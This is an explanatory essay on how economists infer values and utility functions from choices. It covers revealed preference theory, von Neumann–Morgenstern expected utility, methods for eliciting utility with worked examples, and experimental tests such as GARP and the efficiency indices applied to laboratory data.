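# Inferring values from choices, and why individual and social valuations diverge

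## What it means to infer values from choices

Economists and philosophers often work backwards from a choice to the values that would make it sensible. An individual's purchases, bets and refusals are evidence of what they want, and a government's rules on taxes, subsidies and eligibility imply how much it values whatever those rules affect. Besides the choice itself, the analyst must know what else was on offer, and must assume something about how the chooser's values and beliefs led to the choice.

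In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman cites a study by Henderson and colleagues (2011), who used what Kenyan families would pay to protect their water sources to calculate what they would pay to protect their children from diarrhoea. Suppose one such family pays $12 a year to protect its spring but would refuse to pay $15. The family's willingness to pay, meaning the most money it would give up for the protection, is between those two sums. If the parents expect the protection to prevent three bouts of diarrhoea a year, and want it for no other reason, they value preventing each bout at $4 to $5. If they expect it to prevent only one, they value preventing that bout at $12 to $15. Hausman cites the study because the inference depends on what the parents believe about springs and disease.

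Suppose the health ministry pays to protect every spring that costs less than $20 per bout prevented, and no others. If that is the best rule available to the ministry, it must value a prevented bout at about $20. This $20 is the rule's implied value, which is the value a decision-maker would have to hold for the observed decision to be the best one. If the ministry instead paid up to $20 per bout in poor districts and only $10 in richer ones, it would be giving a poor child's health twice the weight of a richer child's. Economists call this ratio a welfare weight. It measures how much a policy counts a gain to one person relative to an equal gain to another.

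The family's figure is an individual valuation, which is what something is worth to a person as shown by that person's choices. A social valuation counts the effects on everyone and weighs them by a stated ethical standard. The two can differ without anyone having made a mistake. The family's choices may not reflect the effects on neighbours who drink from the same spring, and a family with little cash cannot offer much for anything, however badly it wants it. The ministry's $20 is not necessarily a social valuation. It may come from an ethical standard the ministry would defend, but it may equally come from lobbying or an arithmetic error.

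### Rankings and ordinal utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "A prefers X to Y", where A may be an individual or a collective. Economists use the word more broadly than most people do. In ordinary speech, Bonnie may prefer an evening with her friends but stay at home because she promised to babysit. Hausman points out that an economist would say she preferred to stay at home. In this sense, a preference covers everything the person treats as relevant, including promises and duties, so a choice depends only on the person's preferences, beliefs and practical constraints.

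To form a ranking, preferences must be complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each exchange she likes. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, leaving her with her original stamp and 30 cents poorer. The dealer can then repeat the cycle. The argument assumes that she will pay for every preferred swap no matter how many she has already made, which critics have questioned.

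A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes that a person prefers. Hausman pictures a person who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher lines and equally good ones on the same line, and then numbers the lines. She can use any numbers, as long as higher lines get higher numbers. If she prefers bread to bananas and bananas to apples, then 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 900, 2 and 1. The economists John Hicks and Roy Allen pointed out in 1934 that if a function fits a scale of preferences, doubling or squaring it gives another that fits just as well, though squaring is safe only when the numbers are not negative. Utility of this kind is ordinal, meaning that it represents only the order of preferences, so the size of the gaps between the numbers doesn't show how strong a preference is.

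### What choices among gambles add

Suppose the same family farms and must choose between two kinds of seed. The familiar seed earns $40 whatever the weather. A new seed earns $100 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and the two are equally likely. The family's choice depends on where it places the value of $40 between the value of nothing and the value of $100, so the choice is evidence of that placement. Knowing only that the family ranks $100 above $40 and $40 above nothing doesn't help predict which seed it will plant.

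The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes, p₁ to pₙ their probabilities, and u the utility function. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and of $100 at 1, the new seed has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. If the family is indifferent between the two seeds, $40 must also have a utility of 0.5. Such a family is risk-averse, because it considers a gamble that earns $50 on average no better than a sure $40. We can also apply these utilities to choices the family has not yet faced. If irrigation raised the chance of a good harvest to 0.6, the new seed's expected utility would be 0.6 and the family should plant it. A neighbour who ranks the three sums the same way but has a utility of 0.8 for $40 should refuse the new seed with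 or without irrigation.

The freedom that Hicks and Allen described has now mostly gone. Square the family's numbers and $40 drops to 0.25, which would make the new seed the better choice when the family is in fact indifferent. The only changes that leave every choice as it was are to multiply all the numbers by the same positive amount and to add a constant. Temperature scales work in the same way. The zero and the size of a degree are conventions, but if one gap is twice another in Celsius, it is twice the other in Fahrenheit too. Utility measured like this is cardinal, and comparisons of gaps mean something, at least within one person's scale. Between people they do not. The neighbour's 0.8 and the family's 0.5 are no evidence that the neighbour would get more good out of $40, because each scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit. (How researchers obtain such numbers in practice is a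 separate matter.)

### From introspection to observed demand

When economists first built a theory of consumer choice on utility, in the 1870s, William Stanley Jevons and others took utility to be a quantity of felt pleasure or pain, as Hands recounts in *The Road to Rationalization*. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this quantity accurately and that economists should use only rankings, as most did by the 1940s.

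Paul Samuelson thought this retreat had not gone far enough. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), he argued that if introspection could not tell economists how much utility a person gets, it could hardly tell them the rate at which she would trade one good for another while staying equally satisfied. He proposed starting from purchases instead. A consumer who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first, and to be consistent she must not reveal the opposite preference on another occasion. Economists now call this requirement the weak axiom of revealed preference.

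The test requires only prices and quantities. Suppose bread costs $2 and milk $1, and a shopper buys four loaves and two pints for $10. She could have bought three loaves and three pints for $9, so she reveals a preference for the bundle with more bread. The next week bread costs $1 and milk $2, and she buys three loaves and three pints for $9, even though the first bundle would have cost only $8. Her choices are inconsistent, and if her tastes have stayed the same, no utility function that ranks each purchase strictly above the affordable alternative can account for both weeks.

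The weak axiom rules out direct reversals of this kind. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker strengthened it to exclude longer loops, such as revealing a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. According to *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019), he also showed that this was the strongest possible test of whether someone's purchases are consistent with maximising a utility function. Samuelson and Houthakker both assumed that the economist could observe what a consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income. Sydney Afriat removed that assumption in 1967 with a test for a finite list of purchases. If the list passes, at least one utility function fits all of it.

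Economists generally hold that Houthakker successfully completed Samuelson's programme by proving revealed preference theory logically equivalent to ordinal utility theory, as Stanley Wong notes in *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006). The success is odd because Samuelson had set out to do without utility, and the proof showed that a consumer who satisfies a strengthened version of his axiom behaves exactly like one who maximises a utility function. Samuelson may not have minded. Alan Isaac observes in lecture notes on the theory that by 1947 Samuelson was willing to treat the two approaches as complementary, and Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that even the young Samuelson never sided with the psychologists who wanted to exclude mental states from science.

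None of this dealt with risk. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern developed what Moscati, in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility*, calls a preference-based version of expected utility. They started from preferences among gambles rather than from utilities, and proved that if those preferences satisfy certain conditions, there is a utility function whose expected value reproduces them. The conditions are completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence means that when two gambles differ in only one prize, a person must prefer the gamble with the prize they prefer. For example, someone who prefers $50 to $40 must also prefer a coin toss for $50 or nothing to a coin toss for $40 or nothing. Samuelson attacked the theory in 1950 but had accepted it by 1952, as Moscati (2016) describes in *Retrospectives*.

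Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as in the seed example, but a real farmer has only an opinion about next year's rain. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage built on an idea Frank Ramsey had sketched in 1926 and showed that choices can be evidence of that opinion as well. An experimenter can offer the farmer two bets with the same prize, one won if the year is wet and the other if someone draws a red ball from an urn, and vary the share of red balls until the farmer does not care which bet to take. If that happens at 30 per cent, the farmer's personal probability of a wet year is 0.3. Savage's conditions require such degrees of belief to obey the ordinary rules of probability. A money-pump style of argument supports this requirement, since a person whose degrees of belief break the rules can be led to accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

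### Predicting, explaining and judging what is good

An analyst who has inferred a utility function may use it to predict what someone will do, explain what they did, or judge what would be good for them. The inference has to meet very different standards for each use, and much of the disagreement over revealed preference comes from confusing the three.

Prediction requires the fewest assumptions about what a utility number represents. If the farming family's utility for $40 is 0.5, it will switch to the new seed once the chance of a good harvest passes one half, and this forecast can be accurate whether or not the number corresponds to anything in the family's heads. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defend economics in roughly this way in a 2008 essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: "Standard economics does not address mental processes".

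An explanation of a choice has to identify what caused it. If a preference is just a pattern in someone's choices, then "she chose it because she preferred it" explains nothing. Hausman gives the example of private prisons, which Hillary Clinton had proposed to shut down. Their share prices shot up when Donald Trump won the election. Investors wanted high returns both before and after the vote, but their beliefs about prisons had changed, and any explanation of the jump has to include those beliefs. Other philosophers, including Johanna Thoma, reply that economists often have good reason to leave the causes of choice unspecified. That seems right for a stable market, but it is risky when beliefs are changing. A health campaign in the Kenyan villages might double what parents pay for clean water without changing how much they care about their children, and an analyst who had recorded only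 payments would mistake this for a change in values.

Government choices are even harder to explain. If preferences are states of mind, a ministry has none, though it may behave as if it did. The $20 in the ministry's rule describes a pattern in its decisions, and explaining why the figure is $20 requires looking at officials, voters and budgets.

Concluding that something is better for a family because the family chose it requires the ethical premise that people are better off when they get what they prefer. Data on choices cannot establish that premise. In *Some Aspects of Welfare Economics* (1951), Arthur Pigou complained that some economists used "utility" for both how strongly people desire a thing and the satisfaction it brings them, without distinguishing the two. He argued that these can differ even when people are not mistaken about what they will enjoy. *A defence of informed preference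 satisfaction theories of welfare* (2025) discusses the preference view alongside theories on which welfare consists in happiness or pleasure, and theories on which goods such as health, education and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them.

Economists' broad notion of preference makes the added premise harder to accept. Bonnie's evening of babysitting satisfied her preference in this sense, but may have done her no good. Fanciullo concludes in *On Sense and Preference* that "preference" has two senses, one closely connected with choice and the other with welfare, and that welfare economists have gone wrong by missing the distinction.

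Someone who accepts the preference view can take the parents' $12 to $15 as a measure of what protecting the spring is worth to them. It is less clear how that sum relates to the children, who fall ill but chose nothing. Someone who counts health as good in itself would look at the number of bouts of illness prevented, and would treat the payment as at most a clue to what the parents know and can afford.

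## Recovering a utility function from choices among gambles

The farming family's indifference between $40 and an even chance of $100 gave one point on its utility function. To recover the whole function, an analyst has to ask about more gambles and needs a reason to think the answers will fit a single function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem provides that reason for anyone whose preferences meet its four conditions, or axioms.

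### The theorem and why it holds

Suppose a volunteer compares gambles, each of which is a list of prizes with their probabilities. Completeness and transitivity require her to rank all the gambles in one consistent order. Continuity requires that if she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble with A and C as its prizes is as good to her as B. This rules out prizes so terrible that she would refuse any chance of them, however small. Someone who would not take even the remotest risk of death to gain £100 violates continuity, but many people who say they would refuse would cross a busy road to collect the money, which carries a small risk of death.

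If two gambles differ in only one prize, independence requires her to prefer the gamble with the better prize. The usual argument is that her choice makes no difference if a shared prize comes up, and otherwise she gets the prize she prefers.

According to the theorem, a person satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function under which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The analyst may choose only the function's zero point and unit, as with the farming family's numbers.

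The proof also shows how to measure utility. Let the best prize be £100 and the worst be nothing. By continuity, for every sum in between there is a chance of winning £100 that the volunteer considers as good as having the sum for certain. That probability is the sum's utility. Suppose it is 0.5 for £40 and 0.75 for £68, and consider a coin toss that pays £40 or £68. By independence, we can replace each prize with the chance of £100 that she considers equally good. If she cares only about the final probabilities, and not about how many stages a gamble has, the coin toss is as good to her as a 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625 chance of £100, and 0.625 is its expected utility. We can convert any other gamble over these sums in the same way, and she will prefer whichever has the greatest chance of £100.

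### A worked example

Set u(£0) = 0 and u(£100) = 1. These are the two free choices, so every other value has to come from the volunteer. We ask what sure sum she considers as good as a coin toss for £100 or nothing, and she says £40. Then

u(40) = 0.5 × u(100) + 0.5 × u(0) = 0.5.

Next we split each half of the scale in the same way. She says a coin toss for £40 or nothing is as good as £16, so u(16) = 0.25. She also says a coin toss for £40 or £100 is as good as £68, so u(68) = 0.75.

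| Sum | Utility from her answers | Fitted power curve | If she were risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| £16 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| £40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| £68 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| £100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On a graph of utility against money, her points lie above the straight line joining the endpoints, and the curve through them flattens as money increases. The first quarter of the utility scale takes £16, and the next three quarters take £24, £28 and £32. Economists call this shape concave, and under expected utility it means she is risk averse.

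Economists often summarise such a curve in one number, γ, by fitting u(x) = x^(1−γ), where x is the sum as a fraction of £100. The £40 answer requires 0.4^(1−γ) = 0.5, so 1 − γ = ln 0.5 / ln 0.4 ≈ 0.76 and γ ≈ 0.24. A risk-neutral person has a γ of zero, and more risk-averse people have higher values. The £16 answer gives exactly the same γ. The £68 answer is a better check because it did not have to agree. The fitted curve predicts £68.37, which matches the answer to the nearest pound.

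The formula can also be applied to sums far outside the range of the questions, but the results are less believable. On this curve, a coin toss between any sum and nothing is worth 40 per cent of that sum, so the volunteer should prefer a coin toss for £1 million to a certain £390,000, which is hard to believe of anyone who isn't already rich. It's safer to use the curve only between £0 and £100.

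An analyst who does not want to assume a formula for the utility curve can join the points with straight lines. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, use the fact that these lines form the lowest concave curve through all the points. At £50 the lines give a utility of 0.589. If we extend the neighbouring lines, no concave curve through her points can be higher than 0.604 there. Five points and the assumption of risk aversion therefore determine u(50) to within 0.015, whatever formula the true curve follows.

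### The first laboratory measurement

In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee published the first experiment to measure utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense. Their subjects were Harvard undergraduates and members of the Massachusetts National Guard. A subject could stake 5 cents on beating a displayed hand of poker dice, knowing the odds, or decline the bet. Mosteller and Nogee set the utility of declining at 0 and of losing 5 cents at −1. If a subject with a one-in-three chance of winning was indifferent between betting and declining when the prize was A, then ⅓u(A) − ⅔ = 0, so u(A) = 2. They used hands that were harder to beat to find the utility of larger prizes.

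Most of the students had concave curves, like the volunteer's. Most of the guardsmen had convex curves and accepted bets that would lose them money on average. The curves predicted subjects' responses to more complicated bets better than average winnings did, although many of the predictions were wrong.

Mosteller and Nogee also found that their subjects had no exact point of indifference. As the prize rose, a subject accepted the bet more and more often, rather than switching abruptly from always refusing to always accepting. Mosteller and Nogee took the prize at which a subject accepted half the time as the point of indifference.

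### Ways of asking, and what can go wrong

The volunteer's answers were certainty equivalents, since we fixed the gamble and asked for the sure sum that matched it. We could instead have used the probability-equivalent method, fixing the sum at £40 and asking what chance of £100 matched it. This method follows the proof directly, because her answer is the utility of £40. If she satisfies the axioms, she will answer 50 per cent and the two methods will agree.

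In practice, the two methods often give different results for the same person. John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker reported in 1985 that the differences were systematic. One explanation is that a person who starts from a sure £40 thinks of it as hers. She then sees the gamble as a chance of losing £40 as well as of gaining £60, so she demands better odds and appears more risk-averse than she would under the other method.

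Certainty equivalents can also confuse how someone weighs probabilities with how he values money. Suppose someone values every pound equally but treats an even chance as if it were only 40 per cent. He too will say that a coin toss for £100 or nothing is worth £40, and that a coin toss for £40 or nothing is worth £16. An analyst who takes probabilities at face value will infer a concave utility function when his is linear. Only his answer to the third question would differ from the volunteer's, at £64 rather than £68, and careless answers could easily hide a £4 difference. Errors also accumulate, because the answer to the first question becomes a prize in the next two.

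Many experimenters find it easier to get choices than exact sums, so they use a price list. Each row of a table offers the same gamble against a different sure sum, perhaps from £5 to £95 in steps of £5, and the subject chooses one or the other in every row. The experimenter then picks a row at random and pays out whatever the subject chose there, which gives the subject a reason to answer every row honestly. If she takes the gamble up to £35 and the sure sum from £40 onwards, her certainty equivalent is between £35 and £40. But the layout can influence the result. Some subjects tend to switch near the middle of the table, so a list that stops at £60 may produce lower values than one that runs to £95. Others switch back and forth, so their choices don't give a single value.

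Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed the trade-off method in 1996 to get round distorted probabilities. It compares gambles only with other gambles. We offer the volunteer a coin toss for £40 or £16, and ask how large the top prize would have to be in a coin toss for that prize or nothing before she considered it equally good. She says £68. We then ask the same question starting from a coin toss for £68 or £16, and she says £100. In both cases a higher top prize has made up for the loss of the same £16. If w is the weight she gives to the top prize and 1 − w the weight she gives to the other, then

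w[u(68) − u(40)] = (1 − w)[u(16) − u(0)] = w[u(100) − u(68)].

The weight w cancels, so the step from £40 to £68 is worth as much to her as the step from £68 to £100, whether or not she treats an even chance as one half. The man with the straight curve would answer £64 and then £88. Both steps are £24, so the analyst would correctly draw a straight line.

The method still passes errors from one question to the next. It is also hard to use with real payments, because a subject who notices that her answers become the prizes in later questions can improve her later gambles by exaggerating.

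### Reading utility from purchases

Outside the laboratory, people reveal their attitudes to risk when they buy insurance, shares and bets. The simplest case is a claim that pays £1 if a particular state of the world comes about and nothing otherwise. Suppose a farmer can buy claims on a wet year and claims on a dry one. If the last penny he spent on wet claims added more expected utility than the last penny he spent on dry ones, he would do better to move some money across. He stops when

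p₁/p₂ = π₁u′(x₁) / π₂u′(x₂).

Here p₁ and p₂ are the prices of the claims, π₁ and π₂ the probabilities of the states, and x₁ and x₂ the sums he receives in each. The slope of his utility function at x, written u′(x), is the extra utility he gets from one more pound. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, start from the equivalent condition for a single state, πu′(x) = λp, where λ is the utility of an extra pound to spend. Dividing one state's condition by the other's removes λ.

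Suppose the two states are equally likely, wet claims cost 45p and dry claims 54p, and the farmer buys enough to receive £70 in a wet year and £33 in a dry one. The slope of his utility function at £33 must be 54/45 = 1.2 times its slope at £70. If his curve has the power form, γ = ln 1.2 / ln(70/33) ≈ 0.24, the same as the volunteer's. Without assuming a formula, we can observe his purchases at other prices and build up the curve from its slopes at other payoffs. *Asset Demand Based Tests of Expected Utility Maximization* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2014) shows how to do this from any finite list of purchases that a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser could have made.

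The purchases also let us test whether such a person could have made them. Within one purchase, the farmer must receive less in the state whose claims cost more relative to its probability. Across several purchases, the test is stricter than Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference. Suppose that on another occasion wet claims cost 43p and dry claims 56p, and the farmer buys £60 for a wet year and £40 for a dry one. He satisfies the weak axiom because, although he could have afforded the second bundle when he bought the first, the first would have cost £48.58 at the later prices and he spent only £48.20. But no concave utility function can account for both purchases. The first implies that the slope at £33 is 1.2 times the slope at £70, and the second that the slope at £40 is 1.3 times the slope at £60. Since the slope of a concave function never rises, it cannot fall by a larger factor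 between £40 and £60 than between £33 and £70.

This test relies on knowing that the two kinds of year are equally likely. Echenique and Saito do without the probabilities. They combine purchases so that the farmer's beliefs, which are the same on both occasions, appear once above and once below the line and cancel. What remains is

[u′(70) × u′(40)] / [u′(60) × u′(33)] = (45 × 56) / (43 × 54) ≈ 1.09.

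For a concave function, the left-hand side cannot be more than 1, so the farmer fails the test whatever he believes about the weather. Echenique and Saito prove that, for any number of states and purchases, the purchases pass a version of this test if and only if some set of beliefs and some concave utility function together explain them. More than one pair may explain the same purchases, which is why beliefs and utilities are easy to confuse.

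It also matters whether the probabilities change between observations. Kubler and colleagues describe a buyer who faces three states and whose utility for money depends on how likely the states are, so she isn't an expected-utility maximiser. When the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, her purchases look exactly like those of someone who is. When they are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.15, her purchases again look like those of an expected-utility maximiser, but one with a different utility function. An analyst who had observed her at only one set of probabilities would have recovered a function that fitted her purchases perfectly but failed when the probabilities changed.

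Green and Osband (1989), in *A Revealed Preference Theory for Expected Utility*, rely entirely on changing probabilities. They consider a doctor choosing among a few treatments for patients whose symptoms imply different chances of having each disease. The results of treatment, which include pain, cost and the doctor's prestige, are too varied to list and value separately, so they attach utilities directly to each combination of treatment and disease. Suppose a surgeon operates whenever the chance of appendicitis is above 20 per cent. At exactly 20 per cent she is indifferent, so 0.2 times the benefit of operating on someone who has appendicitis must equal 0.8 times the harm of operating on someone who does not. She therefore values the benefit at four times the harm. Her choices also provide a check on the method, because a surgeon who maximizes expected utility and operates at 30 per cent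 and at 60 per cent must also operate at every probability in between.

### When choices vary

All of this assumes that people make the same choice whenever they face the same options. Mosteller and Nogee's subjects did not, and Chen and Liu cite evidence that choices between gambles are consistent only about 75 to 85 per cent of the time. Almost everyone who answers enough questions will contradict themselves, and then no utility function fits all their answers.

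The usual remedy is a random-utility model, in which a person chooses the option with the highest total of expected utility and a random error. The error stands for inattention, mood or a misread question. If the errors follow a bell-like curve known as the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[EU(A) − EU(B)]/σ)).

Economists call this the logit model. The number σ measures how noisy the person's choices are. When σ is close to zero, she almost always chooses the better option, and when it is very large, she chooses each option about half the time. Suppose the volunteer can have £40 or a 60 per cent chance of £100, which have expected utilities of 0.5 and 0.6. If σ is 0.05, she will take the gamble 88 per cent of the time, and if σ is 0.1, 73 per cent of the time.

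The analyst estimates the utility curve and σ by maximum likelihood. For each candidate curve and value of σ, the formula gives the probability of each choice the person made. The analyst multiplies these probabilities and keeps the curve and σ that give the largest product. Doubling both σ and every utility would not change the probabilities, so the analyst again has to fix the ends of the scale at 0 and 1 before estimating σ.

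In this model the analyst uses the frequency of mistakes to infer how strongly someone prefers one option to another. If the volunteer chooses A 73 per cent of the time, the analyst concludes that A is better by exactly σ. That is informative if her errors are equally large for every pair of options, but she may choose erratically because a gamble is complicated rather than because the options are close in value. *Recovering utility* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2023) assumes much less. The chance of a mistake can differ almost arbitrarily from pair to pair, as long as the probability that she chooses the option she prefers always exceeds one half by some minimum margin. The analyst ignores how often she chooses each option and picks the utility function that agrees with the largest number of her choices.

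### How much data is enough

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem guarantees that a person's utility function is unique once the analyst has fixed its zero and unit. Chambers, Echenique and Lambert show that this uniqueness does not ensure that our estimates approach the function as we ask more questions, even when the person never makes a mistake.

Their counterexample is easy to adapt to the volunteer. An analyst could assign a utility of 1 to receiving nothing, 1.05 to £40 and 1.1 to £100. These numbers represent her preferences perfectly. So do 1, 1.005 and 1.01, and so do 1, 1.0005 and 1.001. The analyst could report each set in turn as the data came in and be right every time, but the sequence approaches 1, 1 and 1, which are the utilities of someone indifferent between all three outcomes.

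Fixing the ends of the scale at 0 and 1 prevents this collapse. Chambers and colleagues prove that, with the ends fixed, the estimated utilities approach the true ones whenever the estimated preferences do, provided that the prizes are sums of money and the person never prefers less to more. The proof uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction, in which the utility of £40 is the chance of £100 that she considers equally good. An analyst whose estimate of that utility stayed wrong would therefore also be wrong about which gambles she prefers.

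The estimated preferences must still approach the true ones, and Chambers and colleagues describe a series of experiments that ensures they do. The experimenter draws pairs from a list that includes gambles close to every possible gamble, and eventually asks about every pair on the list. Because more money is assumed to be better, any gamble the experimenter has not asked about must rank between a slightly better one and a slightly worse one from the list.

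When the person makes mistakes, the estimates still converge under some further conditions, but the guaranteed rate can be very slow. For options that pay a sum in each of d states, and preferences that do not change too abruptly, the error bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(2d)), where n is the number of choices. The analyst needs 16 times as many choices to halve this bound with two states, and 1,024 times as many with five. The bound covers the worst case, and an actual experiment might do far better.

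Chen and Liu get faster guarantees by making stronger assumptions. They use the logit model and require the utility curve to be increasing and concave, with a limited slope. If the gambles involve N different payoffs and the person makes K choices, the error has two parts. The first shrinks like 1/N, because a finer grid of payoffs follows the curve more closely. The second scales like √(N/K), because each extra payoff adds a utility to estimate. If the number of payoffs stays the same, quadrupling the number of choices halves the second part.

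The choices also have to involve different payoffs. Asking someone a thousand times to choose between £40 and a coin toss for £100 would measure u(40) very well but give no information about u(68). Chen and Liu recommend asking in rounds. Each round has as many questions as there are payoffs so far, and the last question introduces a new payoff. If the first round starts with five payoffs, the person would have answered 290 questions after twenty rounds, for a curve with about two dozen points, and few people would stay fully attentive for that long.

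Chen and Liu tested their method on a simulated chooser who follows the logit model exactly, so the results show how well the method works when its assumptions hold. Estimating σ along with the utility curve worked much better than fixing σ at a wrong value, which left errors that barely shrank as choices accumulated. With 200 payoffs and 1,000 choices, the largest error averaged 0.154 when the questions covered every payoff independently and 0.236 when some were redundant. Even the smaller error is large, because Chen and Liu measure errors after dividing utility by σ, which they set at 10, and on that scale the true distance between the worst payoff and the best is only 0.1. This setting makes the simulated chooser extremely erratic, taking $100,000 over nothing only 52.5 per cent of the time. Real people are much more consistent, so the method should need fewer questions for them.

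Requiring the utility curve to rise and be concave also made the estimates converge faster. This was bound to help in the simulation, because Chen and Liu had given their chooser a concave curve. Most of Mosteller and Nogee's guardsmen did not have one. An analyst who imposed concavity on them would have drawn a nearly straight line and attributed their taste for unfavorable bets to error.

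## Testing the expected-utility model against what people do

An analyst can fit a utility curve to almost anyone's choices by treating whatever doesn't fit as error. Testing whether an expected-utility maximiser could have made those choices is a separate task, usually done in two stages. The analyst first checks whether any utility function fits the choices, then whether one with the expected-utility form does.

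### Choices that no utility function fits

Suppose a shopper violates the weak axiom. When two goods cost 2 and 1 per unit, she spends 9 on four units of the first and one of the second, written (4, 1), though (1, 4) would have cost 6. When the prices are 1 and 2, she spends 9 on (1, 4), though (4, 1) would have cost 6. Each time, she could have saved 3 by buying the other bundle.

Like Houthakker's condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out preference loops of any length, but it allows two bundles to be equally good. If a chain of purchases reveals that a consumer likes A at least as much as B, she must never buy B when A costs strictly less. By Afriat's theorem, a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function fits all of it.

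To apply the theorem, the analyst looks for a utility level U and a positive value of money λ for each purchase. Because a concave function never rises above its tangent, the utility of another bundle can exceed U by at most λ times the extra amount that bundle would have cost. For the shopper this requires

U₂ ≤ U₁ − 3λ₁ and U₁ ≤ U₂ − 3λ₂.

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When suitable numbers exist, they give the heights and slopes the analyst needs to build the function.

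Nearly everyone who makes dozens of choices violates GARP at least once, so researchers also measure how severe the violations are. Afriat's efficiency index is the largest fraction of every budget that makes the contradictions disappear when we compare each choice only with the alternatives that the reduced budget could have bought. The shopper's index is 6/9, or 0.67. An index of 0.9 would mean that her choices are consistent if we allow for her wasting up to a tenth of her money.

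### What expected utility adds

Suppose the two goods are now claims on money, each paying out in a different one of two equally likely states. The shopper again buys (4, 1) at prices of 2 and 1, but at prices of 1 and 2 she buys (7, 1), which also costs 9. These purchases satisfy GARP, because (7, 1) would have cost 15 on the first occasion. A utility function that favours money in the first state would fit them.

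No expected-utility function would explain her choices. On the first occasion she bought (4, 1), which gives her an even chance of 1 or 4, when the same 9 could have bought (2, 5), which gives her an even chance of 2 or 5. Anyone who prefers more money, and cares only about the sums and their probabilities, should take (2, 5), because it stochastically dominates (4, 1). The farmer's rule of never buying more of the more expensive claim at equal odds therefore holds even for people who aren't risk-averse.

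### Experiments with budget lines

Choi, Fisman and colleagues (2007), in *Consistency and Heterogeneity of Individual Behavior under Uncertainty*, gave 50 problems of this kind to each of 93 students and staff at Berkeley. In each problem, the subject divided tokens between two accounts by clicking a point on a line that showed the possible divisions. The computer then drew one account at random, and only the tokens in that account counted. The two accounts were equally likely to be drawn for 47 subjects, while for the other 46 one account was twice as likely as the other. At the end, the computer picked one round, and the subject received 50 cents for each token that counted in it.

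Subjects behaved very differently from one another. One split her tokens almost equally between the accounts whatever the prices, as an extremely risk-averse person would. Another put everything in the cheaper account when the prices were far apart, as a risk-neutral person would, but split the tokens equally when the prices were close. Expected utility can explain either of these patterns alone, but not both in the same person.

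Subjects were unlikely to pass the GARP test by luck. Choi and colleagues simulated 25,000 subjects who clicked at random, and only 12 scored above 0.9 for consistency. With ten choices each instead of 50, about half would have scored that high, so shorter experiments are a weak test of consistency.

Polisson, Quah and Renou (2017), in *Revealed preferences over risk and uncertainty*, used these data to test expected utility without assuming a formula for the curve or even risk aversion. They list zero and every amount a subject chose, and consider only the grid of bundles made up of those amounts. Expected utility fits if and only if the listed amounts can be given utilities, increasing with the amount, that make each chosen bundle at least as good as every affordable bundle on the grid and strictly better than any that cost less than the budget. The purchase of (4, 1) fails this test because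 (1, 4) is on the grid and cost less, so ½u(4) + ½u(1) would have to be greater than ½u(1) + ½u(4), but the two are equal.

The table gives the number of subjects who fit each model with an efficiency index of at least 0.9.

| Model | Equal odds (47 people) | Unequal odds (46 people) | All 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any utility function | 38 | 37 | 81% |
| Any that respects dominance | 30 | 33 | 68% |
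| Rank-dependent utility | 30 | 33 | 68% |
| Expected utility | 30 | 18 | 52% |
| Expected utility with risk aversion | 23 | 11 | 37% |

With equal odds, everyone who respected dominance also fitted expected utility, so an experiment that used only coin tosses would not have detected any departures from the model among them. With unequal odds, 15 of the 33 did not fit it. All 15 fitted rank-dependent utility, a model in which people may weight the better and worse outcomes by something other than their probabilities.

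The results depend heavily on the tolerance. At a threshold of 0.95, the share of people fitting some utility function falls to 66 per cent and the share fitting expected utility to 32 per cent. With no tolerance, 16 people fit some utility function and two fit expected utility. Choi and colleagues admit that no threshold is the natural one. Still, the successes were not accidental, because when Polisson and colleagues generated random choices that respected dominance at the 0.9 level, expected utility fitted only 13 per cent of them with equal odds and none with unequal odds.

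Choi and colleagues had instead faulted expected utility for leaving out people's particular aversion to disappointment. They fitted a model that included it, and 56 of the 80 subjects for whom they could estimate the model showed some sign of it. Polisson and colleagues found almost no subjects whose choices fit disappointment aversion but not expected utility. Choi and colleagues had assumed that utility follows a power curve, so their disappointment term may have been compensating for a poorly chosen utility function.

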